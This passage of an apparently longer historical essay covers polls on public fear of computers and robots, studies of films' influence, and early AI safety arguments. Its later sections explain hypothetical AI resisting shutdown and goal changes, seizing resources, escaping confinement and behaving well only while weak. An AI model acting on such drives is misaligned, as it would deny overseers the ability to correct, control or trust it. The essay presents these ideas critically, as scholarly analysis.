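HAL, which first appeared on screen in 1968, cannot have caused the awe that Lee measured in 1963. The belief in a thinking machine could equally have come from the name "electronic brain", which newspapers had been using for 17 years, or from Asimov's robots, and Lee's survey cannot show where people got it. Awe is also different from expecting a machine takeover, and closer to the fear of inferiority that Burck reported in *Fortune* a year after the interviews.

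### Canada, 1971

In June 1971, a Canadian firm came closer than most pollsters to asking the public about a machine takeover. The government's Department of Communications wanted to know whether people would accept computer terminals in their homes. Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports how 1,030 people across the country responded to a long list of statements, including that computers "will take over our personal lives". Twenty-eight percent agreed with that statement, but only 4 percent agreed strongly.

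| Statement about computers | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| They will cause unemployment | 71 | 24 |
| They can cause serious errors because they ignore human factors | 69 | 19 |
| They make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62 | 29 |
| They will make people think less | 55 | 38 |
| They threaten our personal privacy | 37 | 48 |
| They can make some important decisions better than people | 35 | 50 |
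| They will take over our personal lives | 28 | 60 |
| They threaten family life | 28 | 57 |
| They can think the way humans can | 14 | 77 |

The statement about computers taking over is vague. Someone might agree with it after reading about Minsky's supposed warnings in *Life* seven months earlier, or after repeatedly receiving incorrect computer-generated electricity bills. The pollsters' factor analysis helps to separate these possibilities. People who agreed that computers would take over their lives also tended to agree that computers would cause unemployment, threaten family life and turn individuals into numbers. The pollsters named this factor "Depersonalization/Loss of Control".

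The statements that computers could think as humans do and could make some decisions better than people belonged to a separate factor, which the pollsters called "Supermachine". A person's answer about computers taking over was therefore a poor guide to whether they believed in a thinking machine. Most of the Canadians who feared for control over their lives had a worry closer to Weizenbaum's later complaint about institutions that depended on computers. They seem not to have been thinking of the very clever machines that I. J. Good and *Life* described.

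The seven factors that the pollsters found accounted for only 53 percent of the variation in the answers. The pollsters attributed this low figure partly to public confusion about computers. Some of the answers do look odd together. More than half of the respondents said there was almost no limit to what computers could do, yet only 7 percent thought a computer was more intelligent than the average person.

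Before the poll, the firm held small group discussions and individual interviews in Toronto and Montreal. In Montreal it recorded an "overall fear of man being taken over by 'robots'", and heard people speak of the computer as a sort of supreme being. The interviews took place in the last weeks of 1970, after separatists had kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister, and many people in the city had reason to feel that events were out of control. But in the national poll the next summer, French Canadians were somewhat less fearful of computers than other Canadians. The firm had warned that the groups were too small to represent anyone else, and people who talk about the future for an hour may also voice fears they would not endorse on a form.

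The people who most feared losing control were generally outside regular employment and worried that personal information would leak from computer files. They also expected computers to change children's lives greatly. The pollsters did not ask what films people had seen or what newspapers they had read, so we can't tell from the poll whether these fears were linked to stories about robots.

### Numbers, jobs and privacy

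That same summer, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine commissioned the best-known American survey of the period, a telephone poll of about 1,000 adults. A little more than half thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, but a larger share thought computers would improve life, according to *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987). A report in the engineers' magazine *Computer*, apparently on the same survey, was titled *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972).

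An American government committee discussed the survey in a 1973 report on personal records. In the chapter *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, it noted that about a third of people in several polls expressed worries about computers and privacy. The committee attributed the computer's reputation as impersonal and inhumanly efficient partly to publicity for the computer "as a poet, a chess-player, and a translator of exotic languages". It added that there was no evidence that anyone could build a computer capable of "taking over" anything it was not programmed to take over.

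This is one of the few official documents to blame demonstrations of AI for the public's unease, but the committee cited no poll in support. A better explanation, from the same chapter, is that computers sent people wrong bills, unjustified demands for payment and duplicate magazines. The committee thought these annoyances contributed heavily to the popular picture of an intrusive machine. Far more people had handled a computerised bill than had watched a machine translate Russian, and in the Canadian poll about half of the respondents could name bills as something a computer had printed for them.

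David Ahl, who edited the hobby magazine *Creative Computing*, ran another survey between February and July 1975. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports that 37 percent of adults agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, compared with 54 percent in the 1971 AFIPS survey. Ahl saw this as a positive shift. About 92 percent thought that nobody could escape the influence of computers, much the same as in 1971.

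The comparison is weak because Ahl's sample was not random. His 843 respondents lived in the United States and Germany, and about a third of them had studied or used computers. Ahl wrote that 36 percent were young people or students, but his table lists 543 young people and 300 adults. Since 300 is 36 percent of 843, he seems to have swapped the two groups. His figures for all respondents therefore mostly reflect the answers of young people.

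None of the 17 statements in Creative Computing's *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976) mentions machines gaining control, although Ahl introduced the results by asking whether people saw the computer as "Monster or savior? Slave or dictator?" The statements cover matters such as health care, credit records, election forecasts and programmers' mistakes. When Ahl later wrote of a "computer monster", he meant one that put people out of work. Adults were fairly calm even about job losses. In Creative Computing's table of results, 63 percent of adults expected computers to create as many jobs as they eliminated and 16 percent did not, compared with 40 and 29 percent of young people.

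Californians were also fairly calm about automation. For *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973), pollsters asked a random sample of 980 adults in the summer of 1972 whether five technologies had made life better or worse. Sixty-four percent said automated factories had made life better, and 19 percent said worse. The space programme received almost the same scores, but 46 percent said atomic weapons had made life worse. Poorer people were more doubtful about the five technologies taken together. About 30 percent of those with family incomes under $3,000 thought technology had made life worse, compared with 13 percent of those with $20,000 or more.

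Worry about privacy was more common in later polls. In January 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a Louis Harris survey in which 60 percent of Americans thought computers had improved life, while slightly more than half thought they threatened privacy. Reese and colleagues surveyed 1,076 Texans by telephone from February to May 1984, and 52 percent agreed that the government would be able to use new communication technology to invade people's privacy. The year may have raised that figure, since it was also the title of George Orwell's novel about total surveillance. None of the survey's five statements was about machines acting for themselves, and the interviews ended before the first *Terminator* film came out that October.

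The answers depended heavily on the wording, so the increase in these figures from about a third in 1971 to about half in the 1980s may not reflect a steady rise in concern about privacy. In the Canadian poll, 37 percent agreed that computers threatened "our personal privacy", yet 53 percent thought it likely that computers would cause a violation of confidentiality. In the Harris survey, 80 percent said that computers made it easier for someone to obtain confidential information improperly, while far fewer said that computers threatened privacy. In both polls, more people believed in a specific misdeed than in a general threat. The Canadian firm might also have found more agreement about a machine takeover if it had described a particular kind, but the surviving answers do not show this.

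The order of people's worries is clearest in Canada, because the same respondents judged all the statements. Jobs came first, followed by computers' failure to account for human factors and the feeling of becoming a number. Privacy ranked noticeably lower, and the idea that computers would take over people's lives was near the bottom. No single poll from the United States allows such a full ranking, but American pollsters rarely asked about takeover, which suggests that they seldom thought it worth asking about.

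### Students and the meaning of a factor

In 1983 Perry Morrison repeated Lee's study in Australia, according to Noble and O'Connor's research on attitudes to library computers. The strongest factor in Morrison's results was a group of negative attitudes, rather than the view of computers as a useful tool. It combined fears that computers would take jobs and dehumanise people with fears about computers' reliability and their "power over the lives of individuals".

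Morrison's students disagreed with each other mainly about the harm computers might do, while Lee's respondents disagreed mainly about how useful computers were. This does not show that Australians had become more frightened than Americans were in 1963, because the size of a factor reflects how much people differ, not how many of them are afraid. If every student had been equally afraid of computers, the method would have found no differences and fear would not have produced a factor. Morrison also questioned students at only one university, the University of New England in New South Wales.

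In *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer* (1983), the psychologist Morton Wagman gave 100 statements to 121 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. He concluded that two of his five factors seemed to reflect concern that intelligent computers might eventually control society, or at least make human thought less special. The idea of control was Wagman's interpretation, since none of the statements behind those factors is about control. One statement is that using computers more will "devalue people's worth", and another is that the ability to reflect on experience separates people from computers. A third concerns whether the student would rather do statistics by computer than by hand.

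His students had firmer opinions about where computers belonged. Each field had ten statements, scored from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 10 (most favourable) to 70, with 40 as the neutral point. On average, students were favourable towards computers in criminal justice (33) and unfavourable towards computers in counselling (52).

In 1972, specialists answered a direct question about takeover in a poll that AI Impacts describes, but pollsters did not regularly ask the public this question. In February 1993, less than two years after *Terminator 2*, *Time* and CNN polled 1,000 Americans by telephone. The question Farley reported was "Have computers made your life better?"

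### Robots in the polls of 2012 and 2014

The European Commission's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), part of its Eurobarometer series, was much larger than any of these surveys. Interviewers questioned 26,751 people in the 27 countries then in the European Union. Seventy percent had a positive view of robots, and 70 percent agreed that robots steal people's jobs, so at least 40 percent held both opinions. Lee had found a similar mixture of views half a century earlier.

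Europeans objected most to robots that looked after people. Sixty percent wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled. But 88 percent agreed that society needed robots for work too hard or dangerous for people. Few respondents had ever used a robot, so most knew robots only from other people, the news or fiction.

The Pew Research Center found a similar objection in the United States. For *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014), it surveyed 1,001 adults by telephone that February. Fifty-nine percent expected future technology to make life mostly better, and 30 percent expected it to make life mostly worse. Yet 65 percent thought it would be a change for the worse if robots became the main carers for the elderly and the sick. That August, Pew published a study of automation and jobs with 1,896 respondents. They do not represent the public, because Pew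 had invited people with an interest in technology to comment. They split almost evenly on whether robots and software would destroy more jobs than they created by 2025.

These results fit a fear that machines will replace human company better than a fear that they will seize power. Someone could refuse a robot nurse for an elderly parent without thinking that the robot has plans of its own. But the pollsters did not ask about takeover, and the warnings by Hawking and Musk came after Pew's February interviews. The polls therefore do not show how many people feared a machine takeover at the end of 2014, or whether that number had grown.

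### Do people who watch robot films fear robots more?

Pollsters did not ask the same question about takeover before and after *2001* and *The Terminator*, so historians cannot even check whether the fear rose after those films. Researchers studying the effect of films have instead compared people who have seen many of them with people who have seen few.

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Laurel Riek, Andra Adams and Peter Robinson asked people which robot films they had seen and measured their attitudes towards robots with a questionnaire. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, the opposite of what one would expect if films turned people against robots.

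Shyam Sundar, Frank Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung found much the same among older Americans in *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), a survey of 379 people with an average age of 66. The more robots from films and other media the participants could recall, the less anxious they were about real ones. Attitudes were also more favourable among people who recalled robots that looked human or had made them feel sympathy. The researchers had started from cultivation theory, which holds that people who watch a lot of film and television gradually come to see the real world as it appears on screen. If most screen robots are dangerous, the theory would instead predict more anxiety among heavy viewers.

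Neither study shows that films made anyone less afraid of robots. Suppose that 100 people who love gadgets have each seen eight robot films and score 2 out of 10 for fear of robots, while 100 people who dislike gadgets have each seen two and score 5. The first group has seen more films and is less afraid, but in this example loving gadgets caused both differences and the films had no effect. Memory could also bias the study of older people, because someone who already likes robots may recall R2-D2 more easily, and someone who is anxious about them may avoid thinking about films at all.

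How people remember fictional robots may affect their attitudes more than how many robot films they have seen. Someone who thinks first of WALL-E may have seen as many films as someone who thinks first of the Terminator. Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer surveyed more than 400 people for *Great Expectations?* (2019) and found that those who knew fictional robots they regarded as bad were more likely to expect real robots to be a threat. This agrees with the result on sympathetic robots. The direction of cause is again uncertain, because people who fear robots may also judge fictional ones more harshly.

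In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether films influenced opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners against these weapons called them "killer robots", and some governments' advisers complained that the public opposed them only because of films. Young and Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that people who had watched more of the frightening films about armed AI were more strongly opposed to the weapons.

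That finding is also a correlation, but the researchers added an experiment, reminding some respondents, chosen at random, of popular culture before asking about autonomous weapons. The reminder strengthened the link between film-watching and opposition to the weapons among people who already consumed a lot of science fiction. The researchers' answer to the question in their title was "yes and no". They asked about opposition to autonomous weapons, which is different from fear of a machine takeover.

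### Experiments with stories and videos

In an experiment, researchers can remove the problem of gadget lovers by choosing at random who receives a story. With enough people, the two groups will contain about the same number of gadget lovers, so any later difference in attitude will probably be due to the story.

Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran such an experiment in a public setting and reported it in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). About 70 people met the Telenoid, a pale, remote-controlled robot the size of a small child, with a human face and stumps instead of arms and legs. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet and others read nothing. Those who had read the story found the Telenoid less eerie. Mara and Appel suggest that the story helped readers make sense of a robot that would otherwise seem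 disturbing.

This is better evidence of cause than the surveys, and it shows fiction making a machine more acceptable. But it is limited as evidence about the history of the fear, because the story was written rather than filmed, it presented the robot favourably, and people judged the robot shortly after reading. People can also find a robot less creepy without trusting it with power. A sinister story might well have had the opposite effect.

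A newer experiment used videos, though not fiction films. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports that the videos changed whether people believed robots could have conscious minds. Those who came to believe it expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots, were more interested in having a robot companion, and were more likely to donate to an organisation that supported robots.

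Both groups saw robots as a similar threat to human safety and jobs. The group that believed in robot minds saw a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive, yet liked the robots more. This resembles Lee's finding that a person can appreciate a machine and also feel less special. The results also suggest that a film can give a machine thoughts and feelings without making viewers expect it to harm them, as *Her* did with Samantha.

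An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner gave people short descriptions of a supercomputer. People found it more unnerving when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able to plan and act, or as an ordinary computer. The 2025 videos may have produced a different result because they showed a robot waiter rather than a supercomputer, or because people had spent 13 years getting used to machines that talk. The experiments therefore do not settle whether Kubrick's idea of giving HAL human emotions made the computer more disturbing or more endearing.

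### How long an effect lasts

None of these experimenters assigned people at random to watch a film about a takeover and then asked, a year later, whether they expected one. Research on another frightening film suggests that the delay matters. For *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers before and after *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. They found that viewers were more worried about climate change straight after the film. In discussion groups held later, the extra concern seemed to have been brief, and most people treated the film as entertainment. Climate change was already in the news, so real events supported the film's subject. There was much less such support for *The Terminator* in 1984, and its effect might have faded faster.

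But a single viewing is a poor model of the public's exposure. By 2014 many people had seen Skynet, HAL and the machines of *The Matrix* repeatedly on television, and had also come across them in jokes, headlines and news illustrations. Small effects that fade after one film might add up with repeated exposure. Researchers cannot easily test this, because almost nobody is unexposed enough to serve in a comparison group. Even people who have never seen *The Terminator* have probably heard of it, and showing them the film in a laboratory would add little to what they had already absorbed from the rest of the culture.

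### Which stories people recognised in 2019

For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal described eight stories about the future of AI to 1,078 British adults. They asked whether people had come across each story, how likely they thought it was, and whether it made them excited or concerned. The eight stories came from Cave and Dihal's earlier survey of 300 works and included machines rising up against people. The study did not try to measure the effect of any film.

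Only two of the stories produced more excitement than concern, one in which AI makes life easier and one in which it helps people live longer. The paper's title quotes a respondent's explanation of AI, and about a quarter of those who tried to explain the term mentioned robots. People clearly knew the frightening stories and had some emotional response to them, but the researchers had described the stories first, so someone who reported concern about a robot uprising may not have thought about one for years.

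The survey also came four years after the open letter on AI, and after much more news coverage, so its percentages do not apply to 2014. Many respondents felt they had no influence over how AI would develop. They said this was because companies or governments held the power, or because nobody could stop technology.

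## Stories and films in the work of the first AI safety researchers

Several of the people whose writings led to AI safety research had read a lot of science fiction, and one was a successful novelist. But over about twenty years, they replaced the resentful robot common in films with a machine that does harm while pursuing some ordinary goal. They often had to explain the difference to people who were still thinking of *The Terminator*.

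### A novelist and a chief scientist

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. According to his bibliography, he first wrote about the "Singularity" in January 1983, for the magazine *Omni*. He developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a symposium that NASA helped sponsor. He expected people to be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end soon afterwards. He called this a singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

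Nine of the thirty numbered sources in Vinge's essay are stories or novels, two of them his own. He used the fiction mostly for illustration. He took the example of a law against thinking machines from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and argued that no such law would work because whoever broke it would gain an advantage. He expected superhuman machines because of the steady improvement of computer hardware and I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He thought Good had not followed that argument to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine that far surpassed people would no more be their tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

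Vinge treated a difficulty in writing fiction as a sign of the Singularity. He wrote that authors who tried to work out the consequences of technology had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful predictions led to things they could not know. This shows that superhuman minds are hard to write about, which would be true even if nobody could ever build one.

Vinge also took Asimov's Three Laws seriously enough to argue against them. He discussed two ways of controlling a superhuman machine, built-in rules and physical confinement. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose masters think a million times more slowly than they do. Such a prisoner could do a year's planning in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and would soon come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge believed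 that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competitors would therefore build machines without them. He did not explain why the machine would want to escape, a gap that is easy to miss because a human prisoner obviously would.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a similar warning to many more readers in a *Wired* cover story, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology's tiny machines might all be able to copy themselves, so that a single mistake could spread. Joy had loved Asimov's *I, Robot* when he was young and knew the Borg, the half-mechanical hive in *Star Trek*, but he had always regarded conscious robots as science fiction. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he respected, argued in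 a hotel bar that such robots might soon be real. The stories had not worried him, and may even have delayed his concern by making the subject look like entertainment.

Journalists soon linked Joy's warning back to films. In October 2000, a New Jersey newspaper ran Dixon's *Manifest Technology*, an article about the warning, under the heading "Our Technological Future: Star Trek or Terminator?"

### The trouble with Hollywood's machines

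Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The next year he published *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length attempt to work out how to design a machine that would want to help people. He thought Hollywood had "trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things".

Yudkowsky's main reason for doubting that an AI would rebel out of resentment came from evolution. Human ancestors lived in tribes, where low status meant less food and fewer mates, so they evolved to resent exploitation and to overthrow chiefs when they could. A computer has no such ancestors, and Yudkowsky thought complicated human traits were no more likely to appear in a program by themselves than pizzas were to start growing on palm trees. He wrote that even a machine that tried to exterminate humanity would not make a speech about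 how people had become obsolete, because "Only Evil Hollywood AIs do that." This is a good argument about a machine that engineers design from nothing, but it is weaker for one that learns by imitating people, because it might learn their resentment too.

Yudkowsky also listed film clichés about AI. In one, a good AI that turns evil instantly acquires every negative human emotion. In another, an AI may misinterpret its mission disastrously, yet it never needs help understanding spoken English. He considered two of the clichés fairly realistic: the spaceship's computer that can beat any of the crew at chess, as HAL does, and the newborn AI that takes over the whole world's computer network in five minutes. He therefore objected much more to the AI villains' personalities than to their powers.

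He found older stories more useful, especially those about wishes that go wrong. In what he called the diabolic kind, a djinn or devil resents its master and twists the words of an order. In the golemic kind, the servant fails to understand the order, and polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper. He said he took the dishes from Terry Pratchett's comic novel *Feet of Clay*, not from folklore. The two kinds roughly match the malicious machine and the indifferent one. Norbert Wiener had used similar tales in 1960 to warn about badly stated goals.

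But Yudkowsky thought people were wrong to conclude from both that they should word their wishes more carefully. A man who decides to cross the street does not worry that he will take "crossing" to mean paving it over, because he already knows what he wants. Yudkowsky therefore wanted programmers to give a machine the intentions behind their orders, which would solve the problem of wording but was a harder task.

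Yudkowsky recommended ten works of fiction at the end of the book, including Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and reviewed some films. He called *The Matrix* excellent, apart from its unrealistic AIs. He thought the cinema version of *Terminator 2* was the better film, but he preferred the plot with about 20 minutes of cut footage restored, because he wanted a machine's behaviour to have a cause in its design. In the restored scenes, a boy switches on the learning function in the robot's chip and tells it to pick up human behaviour. In the cinema version, the robot becomes more human just by spending time with people.

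The institute still used films to explain its ideas. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, uses the evil machines of *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* to show what "unFriendly" means, but starts to qualify the comparison in the next sentence. Yudkowsky could also be careless about films. In a June 2001 message headed "Hollywood considered harmful", he admitted that he had assumed Stanley Kubrick took a dark view of AI after hearing that the original plan for Kubrick's *A.I.* was dark. He had since learned that Kubrick was very positive about AI.

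In 2004 the institute used the film *I, Robot* to draw attention to its work. The day before Twentieth Century Fox released the film, the institute's director announced a website called 3 Laws Unsafe in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004). The site was to have articles, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. Emerson called the film "a wonderful chance" to interest more people in the dangers and promise of AI. *Asimov Laws* (2004), which circulated that May, expressed amazement that anyone still took Asimov's laws of robotics seriously as engineering. It called them too simple, open to different interpretations and "adversarial", meaning that they treat the machine as an opponent to restrain.

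In *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), the campaigners presented themselves as continuing Asimov's own habit of finding flaws in the laws. The film also supported their case, because its central computer uses the laws to justify seizing power. Its robot hero can disobey the laws and helps people because it chooses to, much like the "mind that is humane in nature" that Emerson promised to build. On the day of the film's release, Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, mentioned the campaign above a review, *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* (Carr), and the page drew 639 comments. The institute had reached people who might one day write AI programs, though the number of comments does not measure how many visited its site or changed their minds.

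Other researchers also had a low opinion of film-makers' influence. For *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a robotics researcher in Memphis emailed colleagues to ask what they thought of Asimov's laws. The researcher wrote, as if it were common knowledge, that the public had a general fear of intelligent robots, "fueled by the media and, more acutely, Hollywood".

### A motive without malice

Anyone who rejects the idea of a resentful robot needs another reason to think a powerful machine would harm people. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined someone arguing that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. He called this the giant cheesecake fallacy: concluding that a machine will do something because it could, without considering whether it would have a motive. Likewise,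 a machine that could destroy humanity will not necessarily do so.

In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a survey of disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, the Oxford University philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem. To solve it, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom listed this kind of mistake among the more likely ways for humanity to die out suddenly. In a note, he called the version common in the mass media, a conventional war against robots about as clever as people, extremely improbable.

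Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, turned such examples into a general argument in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He presented it that March at a conference in Memphis, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, shows how he chose his example. An earlier speaker on military robots had joked that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that a chess robot could be harmful too. Unless people designed it very carefully, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". By a "drive" he meant a tendency that follows from having a goal, and the robot needs no feelings to have one. His argument has four premises:

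1. The machine has a goal in the outside world and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. It will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.
3. It will achieve more of its present goal if nobody changes that goal.
4. It will achieve more of almost any goal with more resources, such as computers, energy and materials.

Omohundro supported the first premise with economics. A machine that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off, and anyone selling it tickets can take all its money. Omohundro thought a machine able to rewrite its own program would try to remove such flaws and would end up acting on a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The machine multiplies the number for each possible result of an action by that result's probability,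 adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total.

An example with invented numbers shows why the chess robot would resist being unplugged. Its utility is the number of games of chess it will play in the coming year, which is 1,000 if nobody interferes. There is a 50% chance that its owner will unplug it tonight, before it has played any. If the robot does nothing, it can expect to play 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 games. If it uses the time it would take to play 10 games to barricade the socket, it can expect to play 990, so it builds the barricade.

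An engineer then offers to reprogram the robot to enjoy checkers as well and divide its time equally between the two games. The reprogrammed robot would be content with 500 games of each. But the robot decides before the change, when it still places no value on checkers, and 500 games of chess are fewer than 1,000. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, uses the same checkers example to explain why the robot would resist. A second computer would let the robot play 2,000 games. If that computer belongs to someone else, the robot's goal doesn't count stealing it as a loss.

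The owner of a robot that barricades a socket could still stop it by force. People lose control only if the machine can also outwit or overpower them. To argue that a machine could do this, the safety researchers mostly relied on Good's intelligence explosion.

### Objections to the chess robot

*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, disputes the first premise. A chess program searches through possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. Barricading a socket is not a move in chess, so a program with more computing power would look further ahead in the game but never consider its plug. This is true of programs like Deep Blue, so chess is a rather misleading example. Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine that can reason about itself, its owner and the electricity supply. The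 paper later discusses programs with a wider search, which are the ones that matter.

The second premise reminds many people of HAL, who kills to avoid disconnection. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that the premise treats machines too much like living things, which evolved to survive. Designers can make a machine's goals conditional and keep them under outside control. Omohundro's calculation does not depend on evolution, because the robot protects itself only so that it can play chess. But the point about design is strong, because a robot whose goal is to play chess for as long as its owner wants loses nothing when the owner unplugs it.

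Writing such a goal is harder than describing it. If the designers give the chess robot 400 points for being off, it will still prefer to stay on and play its 1,000 games. If they give it 1,200, it will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by misbehaving. Only 1,000 points would make it indifferent, and even then it would have no reason to keep the switch in working order.

Omohundro listed exceptions to the third premise. A very poor machine, for example, might sell a change in its goals to an advertiser. In another exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, a machine might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to the premise by proposing a machine that treats its current goal as an uncertain description of something outside itself, and so would welcome correction. He also thought that resistance to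 change could make a machine safer if its goal was good. His example was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but would not have wanted to because people would have suffered. The goal would therefore have to be right before the machine was able to protect it.

Some goals need very few resources. A robot that wants to win one game has little use for a second computer. Stealing is also risky while the victims can fight back, and trade may be easier. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2001, again using cheesecake as his example. Even an AI that wanted only to build a cheesecake 200 feet high would find it sensible to get on with people who had something it wanted or could hurt it. But he warned that the AI would have this reason to behave well only until it was strong enough to do without them.

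The objections to the second and third premises mostly show that people might be able to build a machine without these drives. Omohundro agreed, and had argued only that they would have to do so deliberately. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. He had expected people to answer, "let's figure out how to design safe systems", but some members of his audiences stood up red in the face and screamed.

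Reporters turned Omohundro's reasoning back into a film plot. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) reprints part of an article that quotes him, including the step at which the robot decides to stop the roboticist permanently. Its summary of the argument is that the more logical a robot is, "the more likely it is to fight you to the death".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to its largest audience. He held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind just by becoming clever. He also held that most goals would give a machine reasons to seek the things on Omohundro's list. A machine with a bad goal, he added, might behave well while it was weak, since people would otherwise switch it off or change it. If so, good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of safety, but discounting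 that evidence also makes the theory difficult to refute.

Bostrom thought little of Asimov's laws as engineering and suggested that Asimov had probably meant them to fail in interesting ways so that he could write plots around the failures. Yet Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a fable. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper. A sparrow named Scronkfinkle wants to learn how to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle. The fable conveys the urgency well, but owls eat small birds by nature, and Bostrom's argument is meant to work without assuming that machines have a built-in motive of this kind.

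### Two warnings about fiction

In 2002 Bostrom warned of what he called the "good-story bias". If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, he argued, people will overestimate the chance of anything that makes a good story. Audiences enjoy watching heroes defeat an army of robots, but they would not enjoy a film in which everyone suddenly dies without warning, so hardly anyone makes one. Sudden extinction might be much more probable and still seem far-fetched because it is unfamiliar. Bostrom advised people who suspect this bias to give dramatic futures a lower probability and boring ones a higher one.

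He offered the bias as a supposition and admitted that research on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous. He did not say how large the correction should be. He thought it might raise the total probability of disaster, but this is doubtful, because the correction also favours harmless futures that make dull stories. A future in which machines do routine work such as accounting and nobody dies is a duller story than sudden extinction.

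Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's example in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461), he had first used the phrase in a talk in 2003. He thought that correcting for a taste for drama was not enough, because a storyteller has to choose one course of events and can never write "I don't know". His example was a hero who has a 30 percent chance of carrying a titanium sword onto an alien ship, a 20 percent chance of carrying an iron crowbar and a 45 percent chance of carrying a black disc from Stonehenge. No one could enjoy a novel like that, so writers settle on details they have no reason to believe. Ten independent details, each with a 50 percent chance of coming true, will all come true about once in a thousand times.

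He also argued that a film leads people to start with the wrong question. Someone who asks whether machines will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one possibility out of an enormous number. Yudkowsky put this in terms of bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. It takes 100 bits to pick out one possibility from about 10³⁰, and the first 98 narrow them down to four. Most of the work is therefore in finding an idea worth considering, and the film-goer has skipped it. Similarly, reporters did not tell him that the future would be like *2001*. They asked whether it would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*

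Yudkowsky himself had made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. During a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone pointed to a character in one of Vinge's novels who had such a link and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

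Omohundro's chess robot is as imaginary as Skynet, and a critic could fairly ask why it should count for more. Omohundro would have to answer that he used the robot to explain an argument, and that anyone can challenge the argument's premises one at a time. A film-maker does not have to supply premises. In *The Terminator*, Skynet decides to destroy humanity, and the plot works whether or not a real computer would do so.

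### Did fiction supply the ideas, the people or the ridicule?

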